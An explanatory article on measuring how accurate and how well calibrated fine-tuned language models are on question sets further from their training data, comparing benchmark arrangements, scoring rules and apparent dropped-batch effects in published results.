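# Testing language models on question sets at increasing distance from their training data: generalisation and calibration

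## What the test measures: accuracy and confidence away from the training data

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually adapt such a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a short time on examples of that job, often no more than a few thousand. The obvious measure of the result is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. But the model also assigns a probability to each answer, and in many uses that probability matters too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic system that passes a case to a doctor whenever its confidence is low, which only works if the system is more likely to be wrong in those cases.

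Researchers fine-tune a model on one set of multiple-choice questions, then measure both its accuracy and its confidence on several sets. The in-distribution (ID) set consists of held-out questions from the training dataset. The other sets differ from the training questions in subject, difficulty or form, a difference called distribution shift. Researchers group these sets into a small-shift tier and a large-shift tier according to how far they judge each set to be from the training data. The best-known version of the test uses OpenBookQA, a collection of elementary science questions, for training. Its small-shift tier comes from the ARC school science exams, and its large-shift tier comes from MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects such as law.

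### How a letter becomes a confidence

The common procedure is the one that Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, used. The prompt contains an instruction to select one of the choices, then the question, then four options labelled A to D, and it ends with the word "Answer:". The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Yang and colleagues keep only the scores for the four letters and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function, where $z_k$ is the score of option $k$:

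$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The model's answer is the letter with the largest probability, A, and its confidence is that probability, 0.81.

The researcher takes the model's confidence from its output scores rather than asking the model how sure it is, so the test needs a model whose scores the researcher can see. On questions with four options, the confidence can never fall below 0.25.

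### Calibration, and three ways to score it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ the correct one and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. A model whose confidence runs above its accuracy is overconfident.

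Nobody can check this condition directly on a finite test, because exact confidences rarely repeat. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets round the difficulty by sorting the $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

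$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, suppose a model gives five answers with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6, and three in each bin are correct. Accuracy is 0.6 in both bins, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Most papers report this as a percentage, 15%.

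Two other scores use the whole set of probabilities. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability that the model gave to the correct option, whether or not it chose that option:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with the outcome $o_{ik}$ equal to 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest:

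$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} (p_{ik} - o_{ik})^2$$

Some authors also divide by the number of options, which makes their values four times smaller on four-option questions. Lower is better for all three scores.

The table applies them to four imaginary models. Each model assigns the stated confidence to its chosen option and splits the rest evenly among the other three.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
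|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers at 0.9 (3 correct), five at 0.6 (3 correct) | 60% | 0.15 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| Ten answers at 0.6 (6 correct) | 60% | 0 | 1.11 | 0.59 |
| Five answers at 0.8 (4 correct), five at 0.4 (2 correct) | 60% | 0 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| Every option at 0.25, answers picked at random | 25% | 0 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

The last row shows why reporting ECE alone is not enough. A model that gives each of four options the same probability has a confidence of 0.25 and, over many questions, an accuracy of 0.25, so its ECE is zero even though its predictions are uninformative. Its NLL is ln 4, about 1.386, which is a useful baseline for reading published tables. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the more general point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model that ignores the question and always returns the overall frequency of each answer is perfectly calibrated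 but uninformative.

The models in the two middle rows have the same accuracy and the same ECE, but one is clearly more useful. Discarding its answers with a confidence of 0.4 leaves a set that is 80% correct, whereas the other model assigns 0.6 to every answer, so its confidence can't help separate good answers from bad ones. Unlike ECE, NLL and the Brier score reward this separation. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score can be split into one part for calibration, one for how well the forecasts separate cases, and one that depends only on how uncertain the outcomes are.

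NLL penalises confident mistakes very heavily. In the first row, the two wrong answers at 0.9 account for more than half of the total, so a model that is right 60% of the time scores barely better than uniform guessing. Ovadia and colleagues count this emphasis on extreme probabilities as a drawback, and they criticise the Brier score for being largely insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. On tests with few questions, ECE is too high even for a calibrated model. It is sensible to report accuracy, ECE and NLL together.

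### Why fine-tuning makes a model overconfident

Most of the published tests fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheap substitute for retraining all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

In practice, a fixed constant scales the product $BA$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. In the attention layers of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, a square weight matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or nearly 17 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many as the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Ordinary LoRA training produces a single set of weights, and the tables usually list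 this method as MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori".

LoRA saves memory but does not limit the model's confidence. Training lowers the NLL on the training questions, and Guo and colleagues describe how, once a network classifies nearly all of them correctly, training can still reduce the NLL by raising the network's confidence. Raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 on a question it already gets right cuts the loss on that question from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. On new questions, where the model still makes mistakes, it also becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

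Small training sets make this worse because the model sees the same questions repeatedly. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B in steps of four questions and reported results after 5,000 steps. For ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, with 1,119 training questions, that is about 18 passes through the set. The model then answered 66.3% of held-out ARC-Challenge questions correctly, with an ECE of 31.0 and an NLL of 3.28. Putting 0.25 on every option would have given a much better NLL of 1.39. On OpenBookQA, which has several times as many training questions, accuracy was 78.7%, ECE 16.1 and NLL 0.99. These results fit the explanation that repetition is harmful, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

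Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, examined which training questions worsen calibration. They sorted OpenBookQA questions into "known" ones, which Llama-3-8B could already answer over repeated attempts, and "unknown" ones, then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized mixtures ranging from all unknown to all known. With known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown questions the two rose together. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions increased, on OpenBookQA and two other datasets, and even a one-fifth share made it worse.

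The confidence of the model trained on known questions also became less useful for telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Its average confidence was above 85% for both. At step 600, a randomly picked correct answer had a 0.77 chance of having higher confidence than a randomly picked incorrect one, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

This fits well with the account of Guo and colleagues, in which training on a question the model can already answer does little except raise its confidence. Deleting such questions doesn't reliably improve calibration, though. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA.

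Some of the overconfidence may also be there before fine-tuning starts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models, which have only been pre-trained on general text, as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks. It attributes overconfidence to the later stages that turn them into assistants: instruction tuning, which trains on examples of requests and replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The cause is still unsettled, and *BaseCal* (2026) lists four candidates from earlier work, including the forgetting of earlier training and the overlap between old and new data that Wang and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so their absolute ECE values probably include some inherited overconfidence. This does not affect their comparison of known with unknown questions, because both kinds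 of run began from the same model.

The amount of training also affects a model's confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) trained models for ten passes through the data and found that the quality of these scores could change considerably after a single pass.

### Why a check on ID questions is not enough

A model's calibration error can change with the question set, as Yang and colleagues' results for the same plain fine-tuned model show. A developer who measures an ECE of 16 on held-out OpenBookQA questions therefore can't assume the model will have the same error on other sets.

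| Test set | Tier | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | ID | 78.7 | 16.1 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy | small shift | 77.7 | 15.8 | 1.04 |
| ARC-Challenge | small shift | 67.9 | 22.2 | 1.30 |
| Health | large shift | 48.3 | 34.2 | 2.09 |
| Computer science | large shift | 42.0 | 34.2 | 1.90 |
| Engineering | large shift | 41.2 | 38.4 | 2.19 |
| Law | large shift | 37.4 | 35.2 | 2.12 |

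Confidence seems to fall much less than accuracy on law questions. Lower accuracy is expected there, and would be tolerable if confidence fell with it. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, and equals it when the model is overconfident in every bin. If the model is overconfident in every bin here, average confidence fell from about 95% on OpenBookQA to about 73% on law, while accuracy fell from 79% to 37%. In all four MMLU subjects the NLL is above 1.386, which is the NLL from putting 0.25 on each option, so by that measure equal probabilities would have been better than the model's.

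A later paper, *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), gives the same accuracy and ECE figures as Yang and colleagues for plain fine-tuning on the six shifted sets, but lists an ID error of 9.8 instead of 16.1. In Yang and colleagues' tables, 9.8 matches a different checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training). The later table therefore makes the decline look steeper than it is for a single checkpoint.

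Calibration can also get worse when accuracy falls only slightly. Wang and colleagues used a stronger model, Llama-3-8B, and a different set of MMLU subjects. Accuracy fell from 84.8% on OpenBookQA to 79.2% on the business questions, while ECE rose from 11.2 to 18.4. On the psychology questions, ECE was 23.4.

Correcting a model's confidence on ID questions may not correct it on other questions. The standard method is temperature scaling, which divides all the output scores by one number, fitted on validation questions, to soften or sharpen the probabilities without changing any answer. Wang and colleagues fitted the number on OpenBookQA, which lowered the ID calibration error from 11.2 to 9.9, but with the same number the error on psychology was still 21.3. The earlier work on images found the same problem on a larger scale.

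### What can change between two question sets

"Shift" covers several different changes, and they have different consequences for confidence. Guo and colleagues write the joint distribution of questions $X$ and answers $Y$ as a product:

$$\pi(X, Y) = \pi(Y \mid X)\,\pi(X)$$

Here $\pi(X)$ describes which questions come up, and $\pi(Y \mid X)$ how the correct answer depends on the question.

If only $\pi(X)$ changes, the model gets different questions, but the right answer to any given question stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and a move from school science to law is mostly covariate shift. This is the case where we can reasonably expect a good model to lower its confidence, because the questions themselves look unfamiliar.

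If $\pi(Y \mid X)$ changes, the same question can have a different correct answer. For example, the answer to a question about a tax rate changes when the legislature changes the rate, and the answers to many legal questions differ between countries. If the wording is the same, the input contains no sign of the change, so high confidence in the outdated answer is little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar material.

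Changing the answer format also changes the set of possible answers. Going from four options to ten lowers the smallest possible confidence from 0.25 to 0.1, and free-text answers have no option letters to score. Format can affect calibration even when the question calls for the same knowledge. In *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025), larger models became considerably better calibrated when the prompt supplied wrong options alongside the right one, while smaller models still struggled to give meaningful confidences. The layout of a conversation also has an effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that their confidence in an answer was up to 26% higher when it appeared as their own than when the identical answer came from the user.

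A new dataset often makes more than one of these changes at once. If a test changes both the subject and the format and the ECE doubles, nobody can tell which change caused the increase.

### Where the idea came from

The practice of testing at increasing distances from the training data comes from image recognition. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used algorithms to damage the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity, which gave 75 altered versions of each image with its label unchanged. They asked that networks not be trained on these corruptions, so that the damage would be new, but allowed training with other distortions.

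Ovadia and colleagues applied the method to uncertainty by running image classifiers on 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity and recording ECE as well as accuracy at each level. Both got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling gave low ECE at mild levels, but the error rose significantly at severe ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, degraded less. In a smaller experiment on rotated and displaced handwritten digits, the method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images had by far the best Brier score under heavy shift, an advantage that testing on ID data alone would not have shown.

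The severity scale for images is imperfect. Level 3 fog and level 3 brightness are not equally hard, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's errors by those of an older one, AlexNet. Level 5 damage often hides the object altogether, so *SwordBench* (2026), which still uses the corrupted images, leaves that level out. But the pictures and labels are the same at every level, so a difference in score between levels comes from the corruption.

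Researchers can add spelling mistakes to text in measured amounts, but they cannot change a question's subject by degrees in the same way. A misspelt question about magnets is still about magnets. To change the subject, they have to use another dataset, with different questions, difficulty and size, and then decide how far away it is. Yang and colleagues used their judgement, and counted ARC as the smaller shift because, like OpenBookQA, it consists of multiple-choice common-sense questions.

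## Arranging question sets into small and large shifts

Later papers copy their arrangement of question sets from one short section of Yang and colleagues' paper on Laplace-LoRA, a method for making a fine-tuned model less overconfident. The method takes a finished LoRA model, estimates how much the added weights could vary while still fitting the training data, and averages the model's predictions over that range. It worked on held-out questions from the training datasets, but models in real use also receive questions from other domains. So Yang and colleagues tested the model they had fine-tuned on OpenBookQA on six other question sets, without further training.

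Two of the six question sets are the parts of ARC. The other four are groups of tasks from MMLU, a collection of 57 multiple-choice tasks that each cover one subject. Computer science has four tasks, engineering has one, law has three and health has seven, for a total of 15. The groups follow MMLU's own classification of its tasks.

Yang and colleagues justified the ARC tier by its similarity to OpenBookQA, but they did not explain why they picked their four MMLU subjects for the large shift. They may have chosen them because none is school science. The groups also differ from OpenBookQA in level. The computer science group contains both a high school and a college exam, while the law and health groups include exams for people entering a profession. Some of the health tasks, such as nutrition and anatomy, cover topics that children also study in science lessons. The tier therefore mixes changes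 of subject with changes of level, in proportions that nobody chose deliberately.

### The chemistry and physics version

A year later, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, kept OpenBookQA and ARC but replaced the large-shift tier with only two MMLU tasks, college chemistry and college physics. (This is not the Wang team that sorted training questions into known and unknown ones.) During fine-tuning, their method learns an average value and a spread for every entry of one of the two LoRA matrices. To answer a question, it draws several sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities.

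They base this division on level of schooling. They describe OpenBookQA as elementary science and treat ARC as the smaller shift because it is also science, while the college-level material is the larger shift. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) describe both OpenBookQA and ARC as containing grade-school science questions, and the chemistry and physics questions as undergraduate-level and more challenging.

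The column heading "larger distribution shift" covers two different tests. The chemistry and physics version stays within the natural sciences but raises the level, while the original version moves from school science to other subjects at varying levels. The two versions use the same small-shift tier, but their large-shift tiers have no MMLU tasks in common.

The choice of version depends on which questions the fine-tuned model is likely to get. A school tutoring program might well get harder science questions from older pupils, which the chemistry and physics version imitates. A general assistant fine-tuned on a narrow dataset is more likely to get questions about contracts or medicines, which the original version covers better.

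The chemistry and physics version has a further difficulty, because many college physics questions require a calculation but this kind of test makes the model answer with a letter immediately, without any working. In the BLoB experiments, Llama-2-7B with plain fine-tuning got only about 28% of the physics questions right, where guessing would give 25%. A calibrated model this close to guessing would put nearly equal probability on all four options, so for Llama-2-7B the physics column mostly measures whether its confidence falls to match. Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model from Alibaba, got 53% right in the experiments of Samplawski and colleagues, so for that model the same questions test something closer to ordinary calibration.

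### Which papers use which version

Both versions were still in use in 2026. Lin and colleagues used the four original groups. *BaRA* (2026), which adjusts the rank of the LoRA matrices during training, used chemistry and physics, as did *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The method in the latter paper, DALorRA, splits each LoRA correction into as many simple components as its rank and learns how often to switch each one off.

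| Work | Year | Large-shift tier |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2023 | Computer science, engineering, law, health |
| Wang and colleagues (BLoB) | 2024 | College chemistry, college physics |
| Samplawski and colleagues | 2025 | College chemistry, college physics |
| Lin and colleagues | 2026 | Computer science, engineering, law, health |
| *BaRA* | 2026 | Chemistry, physics |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | College chemistry, college physics |

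*BaRA* reports about 100 questions for each of its two MMLU tasks. These are probably the college chemistry and physics exams, because MMLU's high school versions are larger.

The chemistry and physics version probably spread because of the software library that Wang and colleagues released with BLoB. The library includes the usual baseline methods, and Samplawski and colleagues built their method on it. Anyone who starts from that code also gets the two-task tier. Zhang and colleagues' table also includes chemistry and physics results for two other methods: TFB, which adds random variation to a LoRA model after training, and C-LoRA, which makes the amount of variation depend on the question.

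Lin and colleagues may have had a different reason to keep the original groups, which made it possible to reuse results from Yang and colleagues. Besides the plain fine-tuning figures, their accuracies for two other baselines also match those of Yang and colleagues to the last printed digit on all six shifted sets. One is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages several passes. The other is checkpoint ensembling, which averages the predictions of several saved states from one training run. Separate training runs would be unlikely to reproduce all twelve numbers, so Lin and colleagues most likely took them from the earlier paper. This saves computing time, but the comparison is fair only if the new method uses exactly the same questions, prompts and training set-up.

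Other selections exist, such as the business and psychology questions in the study of known and unknown training questions. A phrase such as "OpenBookQA to MMLU" therefore doesn't identify a test without a list of the tasks used.

### Where the questions come from

Todor Mihaylov and colleagues published OpenBookQA in 2018. They started with a "book" of 1,326 elementary science facts and asked crowd workers to write questions that require one of these facts together with some everyday knowledge. For example, answering the question in their paper's title, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, requires the fact from the book that metals conduct electricity and the everyday knowledge that armour is made of metal.

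In the shift tests, the OpenBookQA prompt includes no science fact, so the model has to recall both the fact and the common knowledge needed to apply it. This makes OpenBookQA more like a closed-book exam, and more like ARC.

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, appeared in the same year. Peter Clark, Tushar Khot and Ashish Sabharwal worked on both ARC and OpenBookQA. ARC's 7,787 questions come from science exams for American pupils in grades 3 to 9. One question is which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it, and the options are lustre, mass, weight and hardness.

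ARC has two parts, separated using two simple programs, one that searched a large text collection for the answer and one that relied on how often words occur together. Questions that both programs got wrong went into ARC-Challenge, and the rest went into ARC-Easy. Both parts come from the same kind of exam, so they differ mainly in difficulty. A paper that averages them into a single small-shift score is therefore combining easier and harder questions. Yang and colleagues' plain fine-tuned model was about ten percentage points less accurate on ARC-Challenge than on ARC-Easy, although both count as equally small shifts.

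| Set | Options per question | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 4,957 | 500 | 500 |
| ARC-Easy | 4, rarely 3 or 5 | 2,251 | 570 | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4, rarely 3 or 5 | 1,119 | 299 | 1,172 |

Yang and colleagues scored their models on the validation questions. Samplawski and colleagues and *BaRA* list test sizes of about 500, 570 and 300, which also match the validation column. The usual small-shift score on ARC-Challenge is therefore based on about 300 questions, although another 1,172 were available.

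Because a few ARC questions have three or five options, papers differ slightly in how they describe the dataset. Wang and colleagues list five possible answers, while Samplawski and colleagues and *BaRA* list four. If a program computes probabilities over five letters for a question with four choices, some probability can go to E, which is not an option. The lowest possible confidence then falls from 0.25 to 0.2, and the NLL of uniform guessing rises from ln 4 (about 1.386) to ln 5 (about 1.609). A fine-tuned model should learn to put almost no probability on E, especially after training on OpenBookQA, where E never occurs. Still, two laboratories have to use the same number of letters, among other details, before comparing their NLL values.

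For MMLU, released in 2020, Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues had students collect questions from freely available sources, including practice material for professional exams. One professional law question describes a salesman who ignores a sign warning trespassers and drives up to a house, where an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The model has to choose the option that correctly states whether he can recover damages from the owner. This question is much longer than the one about the mineral, and its options differ in their legal reasoning as well as their conclusion.

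### Professional law makes up most of the law group

All of these MMLU questions have four options. The table gives the number of test questions in each task.

| Group | Tasks and test questions | Total | Largest task's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Machine learning 112, college computer science 100, computer security 100, high school computer science 100 | 412 | 27% |
| Engineering | Electrical engineering 145 | 145 | 100% |
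| Law | Professional law 1,534, international law 121, jurisprudence 108 | 1,763 | 87% |
| Health | Nutrition 306, professional medicine 272, clinical knowledge 265, human aging 223, college medicine 173, virology 166, anatomy 135 | 1,540 | 20% |
| Chemistry and physics version | College physics 102, college chemistry 100 | 202 | 50% |

The health group is reasonably balanced, but "law" is nearly the same thing as professional law. Suppose a model gets 36% of the professional law questions right and 55% in each of the other two tasks. If one pools all the questions, its law accuracy is

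$$\frac{1534 \times 0.36 + 229 \times 0.55}{1763} \approx 0.385,$$

or 38.5%. If one takes the average of the three task accuracies instead, the result is 48.7%. The model is the same in both cases, and a ten-point difference comes only from the weighting. With pooling, improving by ten points on international law would raise the group's accuracy by just 0.7 points.

ECE is even more sensitive to this choice, because pooling changes which answers share a bin. At the same level of confidence, a model could be overconfident on professional law and underconfident on jurisprudence. Pooling the questions would partly cancel the two errors, while calculating ECE separately for each subject would show both. The 108 jurisprudence questions can't cancel much of an error on the 1,534 professional law questions, but the effect could be larger in a group whose subjects are closer in size, such as health.

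A similar problem arises when a paper averages the four groups to get one number for the large shift. Each engineering question then counts about twelve times as much as a law question, even though the engineering group contains only one exam, in electrical engineering.

The table also shows that the original large-shift tier has 3,860 test questions, about 19 times as many as the 202 in the chemistry and physics version. On either of the smaller version's two tasks, one more or one fewer correct answer changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

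### How many questions did the models answer?

The published figures suggest that some tests scored even fewer questions than the datasets contain. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so a single run on 100 questions can score 44% or 45%, but not 44.79%.

Wang and colleagues report 44.79% for a plain fine-tuned model on college chemistry, with a seed spread of 0.00. If every run gave the same score, a single run must be able to produce 44.79%. This is possible with 96 questions, since 43 correct answers out of 96 is 44.79%. The physics figures also fit 96 questions. Physics has 102 questions, so three runs would produce 306 answers, and no number of correct answers out of 306 gives the reported 28.82%. Three runs of 96 questions would produce 288 answers, and 83 correct out of 288 does give 28.82%.

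All 18 chemistry and physics accuracies in the BLoB table are consistent with three runs on 96 questions. A percentage picked at random would be consistent with that only about 3% of the time, so although the two examples above could be accidents of rounding, all 18 are unlikely to be.

A likely explanation is that the programs discarded the last, incomplete batch of questions, as many training programs do when they process questions in batches of fixed size. This is harmless in training, where the discarded questions can appear in the next pass, but in a test it leaves them out of the score. Wang and colleagues trained with a batch size of 4 on two graphics processors, which would make 8 questions per step if each processor took its own batch. Twelve steps would then cover 96 questions, and the remaining 4 chemistry and 6 physics questions would be lost.

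The next table works out how many questions would remain if a program dropped the incomplete last batch.

| Set | Full size | Batches of 4 | Batches of 8 | Batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College chemistry | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| College physics | 102 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| OpenBookQA validation | 500 | 500 | 496 | 496 |
| ARC-Challenge validation | 299 | 296 | 296 | 288 |
| ARC-Easy validation | 570 | 568 | 568 | 560 |

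The other columns of the BLoB results are consistent with this. The OpenBookQA accuracies fit 496 questions and not 500. On ARC-Challenge, six of the nine methods have accuracies that fit 296 questions, and the other three fit 288. Two of those three, including BLoB with ten sets of sampled weights, also fit 560 questions on ARC-Easy and not 568. Most of the methods seem to have run in batches of 8 and a few in batches of 16. If so, the rows of the table don't all describe the same ARC questions. Any single ARC accuracy is weaker evidence, because more percentages are possible with more questions, but the pattern across the two sets is hard to explain otherwise.

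The results of Samplawski and colleagues include all three possible sizes for physics. They averaged over eight runs and used batches of 4 for their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Method in their table | Chemistry (%) | Fits | Physics (%) | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning (MAP) | 53.50 | 100 | 53.25 | 100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 52.75 | 100 | 51.00 | 100 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 48.75 | 100 | 50.74 | 102 |
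| BLoB | 54.69 | 96 | 53.65 | 96 |
| Their own method, ScalaBL | 52.60 | 96 | 53.13 | 96 or 100 |

The results for plain fine-tuning and dropout match the physics exam split into batches of 4 with the incomplete last batch dropped. Those for BLoB and ScalaBL match the same procedure with batches of 8 or 16. The Laplace-LoRA results match the complete exam. For that method, Samplawski and colleagues used separate code published by Yang and colleagues, which may keep the last batch under those settings.

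Four missing questions can matter in a set this small. A model that gets 53 of 100 chemistry questions right could score anywhere from 51.0% to 55.2% on 96 of them, depending on how many of the missing four it answers correctly. That range is wider than BLoB's 1.2-point lead over plain fine-tuning on chemistry in the table above. If the program always reads the questions in the same order, every run drops the same four, so averaging over more runs will not remove the effect.

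Later papers seem to have kept the smaller number. Most of the chemistry and physics accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report fit 96 questions over three runs, including both figures for DALorRA. The accuracies for TFB and C-LoRA do not fit 96, 100 or 102 questions, so something else about these rows must be different, perhaps the number of runs. The accuracies of 55.73% and 54.17% in *BaRA* also fit 96 questions if they are averages over an even number of runs.

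The original arrangement also shows signs of a dropped batch. Yang and colleagues write that they used the public validation split of every benchmark as the test set. For engineering, that split would have 16 questions, and three runs on 16 questions can't average 41.2%, the accuracy reported for plain fine-tuning. Three runs on the 145 test questions can't either, but three runs on 144 can, and dropping the incomplete last batch of 4 from 145 questions leaves 144. The figures for dropout, checkpoint ensembling and the ensemble of separately trained models also fit 144 questions better than 145. Because Yang and colleagues round to one decimal, each of these matches is much more likely to occur by chance than those in the BLoB table. The evidence against the 16-question validation split is stronger, and it suggests that the MMLU scores come from the test questions while the ARC and OpenBookQA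 scores come from validation questions.

All of this is inferred from printed percentages. The evaluation code for each table, or a column giving the number of questions scored, would show whether it is correct.

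## Checking that the tiers are really graded

If the tiers reflect distance from OpenBookQA, a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA should be slightly worse calibrated on ARC and much worse on MMLU. Yang and colleagues' results for plain fine-tuning broadly follow this order. But the same order would appear if distance had no effect and the MMLU questions were harder, so the scores alone can't show that the tiers are graded by distance.

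### Calibration error rises as accuracy falls

The table repeats the accuracy and ECE of the plain fine-tuned model and adds two derived columns. Implied confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. The last column divides the error rate implied by that confidence by the actual error rate. On OpenBookQA, a confidence of 94.8% implies that 5.2% of the answers are wrong, but 21.3% are, so the ratio is 24%.

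| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Implied confidence (%) | Implied errors as a share of actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 16.1 | 94.8 | 24% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 15.8 | 93.5 | 29% |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 | 22.2 | 90.1 | 31% |
| Health | 48.3 | 34.2 | 82.5 | 34% |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 34.2 | 76.2 | 41% |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 38.4 | 79.6 | 35% |
| Law | 37.4 | 35.2 | 72.6 | 44% |

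ARC-Easy shows no measurable loss of calibration relative to OpenBookQA. Their ECEs differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the spread across seeds on either set.

Across the seven sets, ECE rises as accuracy falls, with a correlation of −0.98, and a straight line fits every ECE to within three percentage points. Some of this follows from how ECE is calculated, because if confidence stayed constant, each lost point of accuracy would add a full point of ECE. On the fitted line, each lost point adds only about half a point, so confidence fell about half as fast as accuracy.

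By the measure in the last column, the model does better away from its training data, whereas its ECE gets worse. Its confidence accounts for a quarter of its errors on OpenBookQA and 44% of them on law. The two measures disagree because ECE can be larger on hard questions. For an overconfident model, ECE can't exceed the error rate, which is 21.3% on OpenBookQA and 62.6% on law. Users still need ECE to know how far to trust a stated confidence, but a higher ECE on harder questions is weak evidence that unfamiliar material caused the miscalibration.

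### Why ARC-Challenge is harder than ARC-Easy

The two ARC sets differ by about six points of ECE. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, describe the two programs that both had to fail on a question before it went into ARC-Challenge. One program searched a web collection of 50 billion tokens for the question together with each option, and picked the option whose best matching sentence had the highest search score. The other used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two phrases $x$ and $y$ occur within ten words of each other with how often they would do so by chance:

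$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It picked the option whose phrases had the highest average association with those of the question.

For example, ARC-Easy includes a question about which property of air a barometer measures. Both programs got it right because many web pages state that barometers measure air pressure, and "barometer" and "pressure" often occur together. For a question about which property of a mineral is visible, "mineral" is strongly associated with the wrong option, "hardness", and no sentence in the collection resembled the right answer.

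The questions in ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy are at almost the same school level. Eighth-grade questions make up 41% of each set, and the average grade is 6.8 for ARC-Challenge and 6.7 for ARC-Easy. The sets therefore differ mainly in difficulty.

The shortcuts that work may also change from tier to tier. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a distinction between diversity shift, where the test inputs come from a region that the training data didn't cover, and correlation shift, where a misleading pattern in the training data changes or reverses in the test. ARC-Challenge contains only questions that the word-association program got wrong, so a model that had learned to rely on similar associations would do badly there even if it had seen plenty of questions about minerals.

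Comparing with models trained on ARC itself helps to separate the difficulty of the questions from the accuracy lost by changing datasets. In the BLoB experiments, Wang and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning with and without weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. The table gives accuracies from their runs and from those of Yang and colleagues, all with Llama-2-7B.

| Plain fine-tuning runs | ARC-Easy, trained on ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy, trained on OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge, trained on ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge, trained on OpenBookQA |
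|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 84.7 | 77.7 | 66.3 | 67.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, no weight decay | 85.7 | 75.1 | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, weight decay | 86.6 | 75.5 | 67.6 | 69.6 |

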